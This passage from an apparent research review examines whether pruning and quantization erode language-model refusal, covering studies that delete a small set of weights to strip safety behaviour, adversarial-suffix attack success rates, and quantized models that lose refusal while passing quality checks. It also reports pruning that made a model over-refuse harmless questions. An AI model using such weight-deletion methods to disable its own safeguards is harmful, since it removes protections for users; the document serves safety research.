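A low score also doesn't guarantee removal, because Wanda compares each weight with the others in its row. If every other weight were like A's, B's would be removed first. If the other features had an activation of only 0.1, their weights would score 2.6 and B's would be kept. B's weight would also match A's score if it were five times larger.

Other scores also depend on frequency. SparseGPT ranks weights as Wanda does when features are uncorrelated. When features are correlated, the weights on a rare feature with no near-duplicate may rank higher, because other weights can't easily compensate for their removal. SNIP averages over examples, so a weight that matters in only a few examples scores lower in proportion to their share, though a large gradient in those examples can offset the reduction.

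Using more of the same text would not raise B's relative score, since both Wanda scores grow with $\sqrt N$ and their ratio stays at five. A small sample can also miss a rare feature by chance, because rare features tend to fire mostly on documents about a particular subject. If one web page in 1,000 deals with that subject, 128 sequences from different pages will miss it about 88% of the time. A feature that fires only on such pages then has a norm of zero, and Wanda gives its weights a score of zero, however large they are.

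### Where GPTQ can put its rounding error

GPTQ's rounding errors depend on the calibration text too. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write the average squared change in a layer's output as a sum over directions in the space of its inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\lVert\Delta W v_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions, each a fixed combination of input features, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of the inputs along $v_i$. When $\lambda_i$ is small, even a large change in the weights along $v_i$ adds little to the error.

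Gupte and colleagues use this formula to compare magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, and leave quantization to future work. But GPTQ is designed to minimise the same layer error, so it can reduce the total error by shifting rounding error from directions that are common in the calibration text to rare ones. This is inferred from the objective rather than measured.

In the small matrix from the previous section, the first two features always move along the direction (5, 1) and never along the perpendicular direction (−1, 5). Plain rounding changes the first two weights of the top row by −0.2 and +0.1, which gives an error of 0.18 along (5, 1) and 0.14 along (−1, 5). GPTQ changes the same weights by −0.2 and +1.1, which reduces the error along (5, 1) to 0.02 but raises the error along (−1, 5) to 1.12.

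An example with two tokens exaggerates the effect. A quarter of a million tokens will cover most directions at least slightly, and dampening adds a small penalty for errors in every direction. Still, if harmful requests produce inputs along directions that are rare in web text, GPTQ penalizes errors there only slightly.

### Rare classes in image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that pruning can concentrate damage in some classes while barely changing average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several sparsity levels, pruning by magnitude during training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but in 170 classes the change differed significantly from the overall change. Removing 90%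 of the weights lowered accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are weak evidence. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass by chance, and converting the weights to 16-bit numbers, which hardly alters a network, produced 58. Chance can't explain the counts of 170 or 637.

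Hooker and colleagues also identified images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. They were already hard for an unpruned network, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Eighty-five volunteers then examined 1,230 affected and unaffected images without knowing which were which. Of the affected images, 43.55% required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the unaffected ones. The affected images also more often showed several objects (59.15% against 39.53%) and had wrong or inadequate labels (20.05% against 8.90%).

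Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression hurts predictions on the "long-tail of less frequent instances". But their volunteers mostly recorded difficulty and ambiguity, which are different from rarity. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle, for example, is ambiguous but not unusual. Most ImageNet classes also have similar numbers of training images. The study is good evidence that average accuracy can hide concentrated losses, but weaker evidence that rarity causes them.

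Medical images offer a more direct test, because some diseases really are rare in the training data. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used a set of chest X-rays in which the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88, and a set of skin images in which the most common label had 54 times as many as the rarest. They pruned two types of network to sparsities of up to 95% using magnitude, SNIP, GraSP (a gradient-based method) and random deletion. For each disease they recorded average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with the disease above images without it.

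As sparsity increased, rare diseases generally lost 20% of their average precision sooner than common ones, and they had lost more by 95% sparsity. This pattern appeared with all four methods, though there were exceptions, and the results for the rarest diseases are noisy (one had only 55 test images).

That includes random deletion, which uses no importance score, so a score that undervalues rare cases can't be the whole explanation. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network sees common diseases so often that it learns several redundant ways to recognise them, whereas a rare disease depends on fewer pathways. Any large deletion is then more likely to stop the network recognising a rare disease. Refusal could be vulnerable for the same reason, because a model learns it from relatively few examples. If so, a better importance score would not fully protect it.

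SNIP preserved performance on rare diseases best, but the methods pruned at different stages, which confounds the comparison. Khalid and colleagues applied magnitude and random pruning to trained networks and did not retrain them. They applied SNIP and GraSP before training on the medical images, when the network had not yet learned any of the diseases. SNIP's advantage may therefore come as much from the later training as from its score. Its remaining losses on rare diseases show that a sparser network learns them less well, not that pruning removed something already learned.

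### Rare features in language models

In language models, rare features seem to survive better than common ones. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction in activation space, and ideally it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Researchers also call these items features, but this section calls them dictionary features to distinguish them from a layer's input features. A dictionary feature fires on a token when it is part of the sum for that token.

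Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if the pruned model's autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They sorted the original features into five groups by how often they fired. In 15 of 17 conditions, features that fired more often were much less likely to survive, and in 11 of the 17, survival fell from each group to the next more frequent one. In the two exceptions, pruning had destroyed almost every feature.

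| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% | 64.2 → 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% | 64.2 → 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% | 410 → 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 410 → 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% | 17.7 → 20.9 |
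| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 17.7 → 2,583 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% | 17.7 → 53.1 |

Several of these models had stopped working as language models, including the one that produced the most quoted comparison, 76.0% against 14.6%. The most informative row is Llama pruned to 30% with Wanda, because its perplexity hardly rose, and rare features did better there too.

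Wanda's formula discounts rarely active inputs and magnitude doesn't, so the advantage of rare features should shrink under Wanda, and it did. On Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, the survival rate of the rarest fifth of features was 5.2 times that of the most frequent fifth under magnitude pruning and 2.4 times under Wanda. On Llama at 50%, the ratio was 51 under magnitude pruning and 4 under Wanda. But rare features still survived more often under Wanda than under magnitude pruning, because Wanda did less damage to features of every frequency. Gupte and colleagues also found that Wanda did less damage overall. When they removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders trained on the original model explained 86% of the variance in the activations after Wanda and 79% after magnitude pruning, compared with 88% before pruning.

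Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on heavily shared weights, so many deletions affect them, while rare features depend on more specific combinations that pruning is less likely to disrupt all at once. Khalid and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation for rare diseases, and neither team tested its explanation.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result. The models have only one to two billion weights. The autoencoders were trained, and Wanda was calibrated, only on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Such pages contain few harmful requests, so the autoencoders may never have learned features that fire only on those requests.

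A more serious problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points, or seeds, often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Borobia and colleagues found that below 4% were shared between seeds, whereas 50–80% matched between an original model and a lightly pruned one. They conclude from this gap that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

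However, they used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between conditions. If both autoencoders in a comparison started from seed 0, they began with identical dictionaries, and that alone could produce many of the matches. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed produced the positive results in another matching study. The problem could be worst for rare features. An autoencoder of this type mainly adjusts a feature when that feature fires, so a rare feature may stay close to its starting direction and match its counterpart in the other autoencoder, however pruning has changed the model.

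Rare features are harder to match when the seeds differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared under another seed fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for features that almost always reappeared. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were not shared, though many of the unshared features fired often. Repeating the pruning comparison with different seeds would show how much of the rare features' advantage remains.

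Survival in this sense also did not predict importance when Borobia and colleagues removed dictionary features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average effects of the 100 features with the best matches after pruning and the 100 with the worst differed by at most 1.2%. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference, because removing a feature involved replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed 37% of the variance on the unpruned Gemma 3. That error could easily hide the effect of a single feature.

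*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* avoids the seed problem by applying one fixed autoencoder to both the original and the compressed model. A feature counts as surviving here if its activations on the same tokens before and after compression have a correlation above 0.9. Plain rounding of Gemma 2 2B to 6 bits raised perplexity by only 4%, but 51.3% of the features survived. Frequent features again fared worse than rare ones under both rounding and magnitude pruning, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on a shared seed.

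A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of its survival. On Gemma, 5% of features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. The proposed explanation is that compression disturbs all activations somewhat, but a strong signal remains recognisable. This suggests that a rarely active feature can survive compression if it fires strongly.

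But the analysis leaves out every feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which is more than half of Gemma's dictionary. A feature as rare as B in the worked example would be far below the cut-off. Plain rounding and magnitude pruning also don't use activations, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when the compression method itself discounts rare inputs. Only the Wanda conditions of Borobia and colleagues test that.

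### Why rare classes, rare features and rarely active weights differ

These studies use "rare" for different things and measure loss in different ways:

| Study | What is rare | What counts as loss | Does the compression method use activations or gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Atypical or difficult images | The usual prediction changes | Magnitude pruning: no |
| Khalid and colleagues | Diseases with few training images | Average precision falls | Magnitude and random: no; SNIP and GraSP: gradients |
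| Borobia and colleagues | Dictionary features that fire on few tokens | The pruned model's dictionary has no close match | Magnitude: no; Wanda: activations |
| *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* | Dictionary features that fire on few tokens, but more than 0.1% | Activations before and after no longer correlate closely | Plain rounding and magnitude: no |

None of them tracks rarely active weights, meaning weights whose inputs are seldom large. A network could recognise a hernia by combining shapes and textures that it also uses on every other X-ray, so the weights it uses to detect this rare disease would be active all the time.

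The same can hold for a rare dictionary feature. Gupte and colleagues describe a common hypothesis, superposition, that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The dictionary for Gemma 3 1B had 9,216 features for activations with 1,152 components, or eight features per component. If the hypothesis is right, a rare feature is spread over components that common features also use. Those components are often large, so Wanda gives their weights ordinary scores even though the rare feature hardly ever fires. This would explain how rare features can survive a method that gives low scores to weights on rarely active inputs.

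The penalty applies in full only where a behaviour depends on inputs that are rarely active on ordinary text. Examples are a neuron that responds to a single kind of request and an expert that the router seldom selects. Refusal is therefore more exposed to this kind of loss if it relies on such specialised parts than if it relies on weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

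## Whether safety behaviour sits in a small set of weights

The hypothesis's second premise is that refusal depends on specialised weights. One test is to delete the weights that score highest on refusals and see whether the model stops refusing but otherwise works as before. But refusing also takes general ability. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a grammatical reply. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that contribute only to safety.

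### Subtracting the weights that matter for ordinary answers

Their method uses two calibration sets. One pairs harmful requests with the model's own refusals. The other pairs instructions with ordinary answers, without anything related to safety. They score every weight on both sets with SNIP, using 128 examples from each. Within each row of a weight matrix, they take the top $q$% of weights for refusals and drop any that are also in the top $p$% for ordinary answers:

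$$S(p,q)=S^{\text{safety}}(q)-S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

The remaining weights matter a lot for refusing and less for everything else. (Wei and colleagues call them "neurons", but they are individual weights.)

Wei and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights on 100 harmful requests that were not used to compute the importance scores. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with and without an adversarial suffix after the request, and they measured utility as mean accuracy on six standard tasks. Before any weights were deleted, the smaller model had an ASR of about 0 on requests without a suffix and an accuracy of 0.58.

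| Model | Weights deleted | ASR, plain requests | ASR, adversarial suffix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 13B | 0.72% | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Deleting under 3% of the weights removed nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. After smaller deletions, the models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests but no longer resisted adversarial prompts. This is clearest in the 13B model, where adversarial suffixes never worked before the deletion.

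When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and deleted the weights that scored highest on refusals, the 7B model also lost its safety behaviour, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tasks offer two answers and three offer four. The highest-scoring weights for refusal are therefore also essential for general ability, and a model without them may be unable to write a refusal or anything else.

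The result with subtraction also separates safety from general ability less cleanly than it appears to. The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's margin over chance. The study detects refusals by stock phrases, so some of the 92% counted as non-refusals could be damaged text.

Wei and colleagues separated safety from general ability more cleanly by deleting directions instead of individual weights. In each weight matrix, they looked for combinations of outputs that are prominent in refusals but not in ordinary answers. Removing at most 6 of the 7B model's 4,096 directions per matrix raised the ASR on plain requests to 0.71 and left accuracy at 0.58. But refusal can depend on very few directions and still be spread over many weights, because each direction mixes many of a layer's outputs and removing one slightly changes a large share of the weights in the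 matrix.

Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler way of finding safety-critical parts. They trained a small classifier on each attention head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier was more than 95% accurate for about half of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model. For the same loss of utility, deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged safety less than deleting weights chosen by subtraction, so a head can carry information about harm even when refusal doesn't depend on it.

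### Overlap between layers, and freezing the weights

Wei and colleagues ranked weights by their importance for safety and for utility, and took the top 5% of each. Removing the top utility weights from the top safety weights left 2.41% of all weights, so about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. If the two rankings were unrelated, only about one in twenty would be.

The overlap is larger in the attention layers than in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The same pattern appears when the comparison uses directions. If any weights serve safety alone, they are more likely to be in the MLP layers.

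Freezing the safety-critical weights did not reliably preserve refusal during later training, as it should have if refusal needed only those weights. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary instructions, which can erode refusal even when the data is harmless. With 50 examples, the ASR rose to 0.91 whether they froze nothing or the 48% of weights with the highest safety scores. Freezing 67% lowered it only to 0.85. Freezing helped more with 10 examples, where freezing 48% of weights lowered the ASR from 0.53 to 0.34. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

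This result is contested. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which freezing did preserve safety. Those studies froze larger units, one whole neurons and the other whole layers.

### What the sign of a score adds

Because Wei and colleagues use absolute values in SNIP, a high score means that deleting the weight would make a refusal either much more or much less likely, but doesn't indicate which. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, keep the sign:

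$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

Deleting a weight changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I_{ij}$. If the score is negative, deletion raises the loss and makes the response less likely, which means the weight supports the response. If the score is positive, the weight works against it. Take three weights and two examples:

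| Weight | Example 1 | Example 2 | Unsigned score | Signed score | Effect of deletion on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Less likely |
| B | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 | More likely |
| C | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | No change on average |

The unsigned score ranks all three equally. The effects of deleting A and B together would roughly cancel out, and deleting C would have no effect on average. A method that uses unsigned scores may therefore have to delete many weights to get a net effect.

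Orgad and colleagues mainly studied the weights a model needs to write harmful answers, rather than those it needs to refuse. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Deleting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even after an attack had disabled refusal. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar magnitude had almost no effect, and deleting the next-highest-scoring weights had a weaker effect.

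These tiny sets of weights support harmful answers, not refusal, and deleting them made the models refuse more. General test scores changed little, but Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%.

The results for refusal itself are less clear, because signed scores calculated on refusals did not identify a set of weights whose deletion properly removed refusal. A likely reason is that when a model samples its own text, the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero over the samples. Signed scores on a model's own refusals may therefore be mostly noise.

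Orgad and colleagues had more success deleting weights whose signed scores indicated that they made harmful answers less likely. Deleting these weights from Llama 3.1 8B cut its refusal rate from 85% to 6%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68% to 67%. Deleting the weights selected by the unsigned method of Wei and colleagues, about 2,600 times as many, cut the refusal rate to 11% and trivia accuracy to 63%.

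Orgad and colleagues report a 0.02% overlap between these two sets and describe it as near zero, which may be misleading. Elsewhere they measure overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the total number of distinct weights in the two sets. When one set is 2,600 times larger than the other, this ratio can't exceed 0.04%, so a value of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If the figure is instead the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, the overlap is far below what chance would produce. The result shows that a much smaller set can be enough to disrupt refusal, but it is weak evidence that two separate sets exist.

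Deleting most of the larger set was also unnecessary. Orgad and colleagues repeated the deletion in a limited range of the model's transformer blocks, which are repeated units of attention and MLP layers. Deleting the set's weights in five to seven consecutive blocks, or 11–16% of the total, removed refusal as fully as deleting the whole set. They found no comparably short range for the weights that support harmful answers.

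### Whether other data would pick the same weights

If refusal has its own fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same set. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with the collection Wei and colleagues used and nine samples from another source. For each model, they divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten resulting sets by the number that appeared in at least one. A value of 1 would mean the ten sets were identical.

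Across four models, the sets of safety weights found with different collections of requests had an overlap of 0.28–0.46 with SNIP and 0.55–0.72 with Wanda. Removing the utility weights, which also matter for ordinary answers, lowered these ranges to 0.15–0.26 and 0.25–0.37, so much of the overlap had come from those weights. In one SNIP comparison on the 7B Llama 2 model, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Collections on similar subjects tended to give more similar sets, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the topic of the requests.

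Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable safety region. Their criterion is strict, though, because a weight has to appear in all ten sets to count as shared. An overlap of 0.18 means that at least 18% of the weights in each set appear in all the others, whereas ten random sets of about 1% of the weights would share almost none. Li, Su and colleagues did not test how deleting those shared weights affects refusal, so there may still be a small core that matters for every kind of harmful request.

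In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment training and extracted the main directions of change. If these directions were specific to safety, later training on harmful answers should interact with them differently from training on mathematics.

Training on mathematics and training on harmful answers had about the same share of their changes along the alignment directions. In both cases, keeping only that part of the change preserved more of the effect than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along the alignment directions, harmfulness and accuracy in mathematics fell together. They conclude that the model's behaviour in general is sensitive to changes along these directions.

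This is compatible with the deletion experiments of Wei and colleagues, because those test which weights a finished model needs, not which ones training changed. But it does mean that safety training can alter weights that aren't specific to safety.

### A test on whole components

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* gives the most direct evidence against a small critical set. The study divided the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.6-13B into 81 components, consisting of attention layers, MLP layers and the projector, which passes image information to the language model. It then used activation patching to find the components behind refusal. This method runs the model on a harmful input, replaces one component's activations with those from a matching harmless input, and measures how much the balance between refusing and complying shifts.

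The study then pruned different groups of components. A language model judged the responses to 420 harmful inputs and separated genuine refusals from incoherent text.

| Part pruned to 50% sparsity | Genuine refusals | Incoherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| 30 "safety-critical" components | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 random components (average of ten draws) | 32.6% | 2.2% |
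| The other 51 components | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| Whole model | 22.0% | 22.0% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components reduced refusal no more than pruning random ones did. Pruning the projector alone lowered refusal by only about three points, even though it had the largest effect in the patching test.

The experiment shows that ordinary pruning of these components isn't especially harmful to refusal, but it doesn't show that the model could refuse without them. The low rates of incoherent text imply that the study removed only half the weights inside the chosen components and left the rest of the model intact. If it used Wanda to choose which weights to remove, as it did for the whole model, the highest-scoring weights stayed in place. The comparison is also weaker because the random groups contained critical components, about 11 in each group of 30 if the draws covered all 81 components.

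### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably comes from the models. Wei and colleagues chose Llama 2 chat for its extensive safety training, and it refused nearly all of their plain requests. LLaVA refused only 39% before pruning, so it had much less refusal to lose. Safety training may also make safety-related weights easier to separate. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The reduction was 92.2% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 47.5% in the version without alignment training. These figures concern the weights behind harmful answers, and the same may not hold for refusal.

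The unit of deletion also matters. Wei and colleagues select weights row by row, so before the subtraction their set takes the same share from every row of every matrix and can't consist of a few components. A small number of critical weights spread across many components would explain both their result and the one on LLaVA. Deleting exactly those weights would destroy refusal, while deleting half the weights in any particular group of components would remove only some of them.

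If deleting a set of weights stops a model refusing, the intact model needed something in that set to refuse. But the set may not be sufficient to produce refusals by itself, and other sets may be equally necessary. Orgad and colleagues draw the same distinction between necessary and sufficient for the weights behind harmful answers, noting that a model that kept only those weights would collapse.

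Freezing has the same problem, because refusal also depends on weights that remain free to change. But compression can damage refusal by removing just one necessary set of weights. The deletion experiments therefore support the idea that losing a small share of weights could destroy refusal, even if refusal has no single location.

### Whether the critical weights are rarely active

None of these experiments shows that the safety-critical weights are rarely active. A weight can get a high SNIP score on refusals because its input is large, the weight itself is large, or the loss is sensitive to its output. Of these, only the size of the input reflects how active the weight is.

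A weight in the set found by Wei and colleagues also need not score low on ordinary text. In their best results, the subtraction excludes only the top few percent of utility weights, so a weight that just misses that group could still rank in the top tenth and would easily survive pruning to 50% sparsity. Their ordinary examples were also instructions with answers, whereas compression usually uses web pages.

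Wanda scores would be more informative here because a weight's magnitude is the same on both calibration sets. If a weight ranks higher in its row on refusals than on ordinary answers, its input must be larger relative to some of the other inputs when the model refuses. But Wei and colleagues used only SNIP for the subtraction. Li, Su and colleagues also applied it to Wanda scores, but measured only how much the resulting sets overlap. Also, an input that is larger during refusals can still be active all the time.

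A direct test would be to run the uncompressed model on a large sample of web text and record how often the input to each critical weight is as large as it typically is for harmful requests. Other weights of similar magnitude in the same rows would serve as a comparison. The next step would be to calculate Wanda scores on the same text and count how many critical weights fall below the 50% cut-off.

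If the inputs to the critical weights are seldom large and most of those weights fall below the cut-off, both premises of the hypothesis hold for the same weights. Restoring only those weights in a pruned model would then show whether removing them caused the loss of refusals. If the inputs are often large on web text, any loss of refusals needs another explanation, such as the lack of redundant pathways that Khalid and colleagues propose for rare diseases.

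## What happens to safety after ordinary compression

Researchers can test the hypothesis's conclusion without knowing which weights refusal depends on. They compress a model by a standard method, without trying to preserve safety, and measure refusal and utility before and after. If the hypothesis holds, refusal should fall while utility stays about the same. This happens in some quantized models. Heavily pruned models also refuse less, but they lose many other abilities too.

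### Quantized models that pass quality tests

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety tests on a quantized model whose quality had held up. The study covers 51 versions of six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Eleven versions are 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ. The other 40 use formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and range from 16 bits down to about 2. Every version answered 735 quality prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts.

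A version counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Quality here is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The baseline is the 16-bit model or, if there isn't one, the most precise version available. Nine versions met this definition. A tenth, marked with an asterisk, narrowly missed the quality threshold.

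| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B* | llama.cpp, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
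| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

All the changes in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, so each rate was probably measured on 220 prompts. A 12-point drop would then mean about 27 fewer refusals.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are on the list. The two versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality test would have revealed the problem. Only the two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B had no serious problem. The llama.cpp formats did much better. One of the six 4-bit versions failed Kadadekar's combined checks, and none failed at 5 bits or above.

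This contrast fits the hypothesis, because AWQ and GPTQ rely on calibration text and the llama.cpp formats by default do not. But Kadadekar also ran the two groups in different programs. Programs can format a request differently before passing it to the model, which can greatly change how often the model refuses. When Chhabra and Khalili attacked an uncompressed Llama 2 chat model by manipulating how it samples its answers, the ASR was 0.6% with the usual markers around each request and 27% without them. If Kadadekar's baselines ran in the same program as the llama.cpp formats, some of the lost refusals could come from the change of program. The quality scores of Llama 3.2 1B also suggest that the program had an effect, because they rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, and rounding is unlikely to make a model that much better.

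The size of the drops is uncertain too, because the refusal rates in the table appear to have been measured by searching responses for stock phrases. This method misses refusals worded in other ways, so it would overstate the loss in the dangerous versions, which tended to vary their wording more. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

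A language model, Gemma 3 12B, also labelled the answers. By its labels, the largest change in refusal was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so refusal very probably did collapse in some versions. But the largest change for the 3-bit llama.cpp format was 8 points, which would take that version of Llama 3.2 1B off the list. For a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B that isn't on the list, the refusal rates from the phrase list and from Gemma's labels differed by 65 points.

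Judge models also sometimes label the same answer differently. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's for 91.1% of answers to plain harmful requests and 86.1% of answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get past refusal). Most of the differences were on harmful answers with a disclaimer, which Claude labelled more strictly. Kadadekar reports that the new labels changed none of the ten classifications. No human labelled the answers, so mistakes that both judges make would go unnoticed.

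Quality measures did not reliably predict these losses. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if the signs were random, a pair would have mixed signs across six models 97% of the time. The mixed signs could mean that quality and safety are unrelated within each model, or that a handful of versions per model is too few to show a relationship.

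The wording of refusals was a better warning. Kadadekar combined four measures of it into an index that flags 22 of the 45 compressed versions for a full safety test, including all ten in the table. But Kadadekar tuned the index on the same 45 versions, and the variety of refusal openings alone is enough to flag nine of the ten.

### Refusal in Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measured much smaller losses in English. They quantized three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and gave them the same harmful prompts in three languages. A language model classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, averaged over three runs.

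| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

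In English, no 4-bit version lost more than 5 points. GPTQ lowered all three models' scores by 7 to 8 points in Korean and halved Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic. FP8 and LLM.int8(), two 8-bit methods that set the scale for activations while the model runs, changed no score by more than 4 points.

Larger losses outside English could mean that refusal in those languages is especially fragile, or just that the model has become worse at the languages. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) provides a partial check because it tested the same Llama and Qwen models on general-knowledge questions in many languages. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 42% in Arabic and from 56% to 47% in Korean, so its lost refusals may be part of a wider decline. Qwen's accuracy fell by only about one point in each language, while its share of safe answers fell by 7 points in Korean and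 9 in Arabic, which is closer to the selective loss the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is rough because each team did its own quantization, the test had only 400 questions per language, and some of the lost safe answers may have been replaced by invalid text rather than harmful text.

Elsewhere in the same study, invalid text was counted as successful attacks. SmoothQuant, which reduces both weights and activations to 8 bits, left Gemma producing only irrelevant or meaningless answers. On two English tests whose classifiers had no category for such text, Gemma's ASR rose from 5% and 9% to 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues left this case out of their later analysis. The error was easy to spot because every answer was invalid. If only one answer in five were meaningless, the result would look like an ordinary loss of safety.

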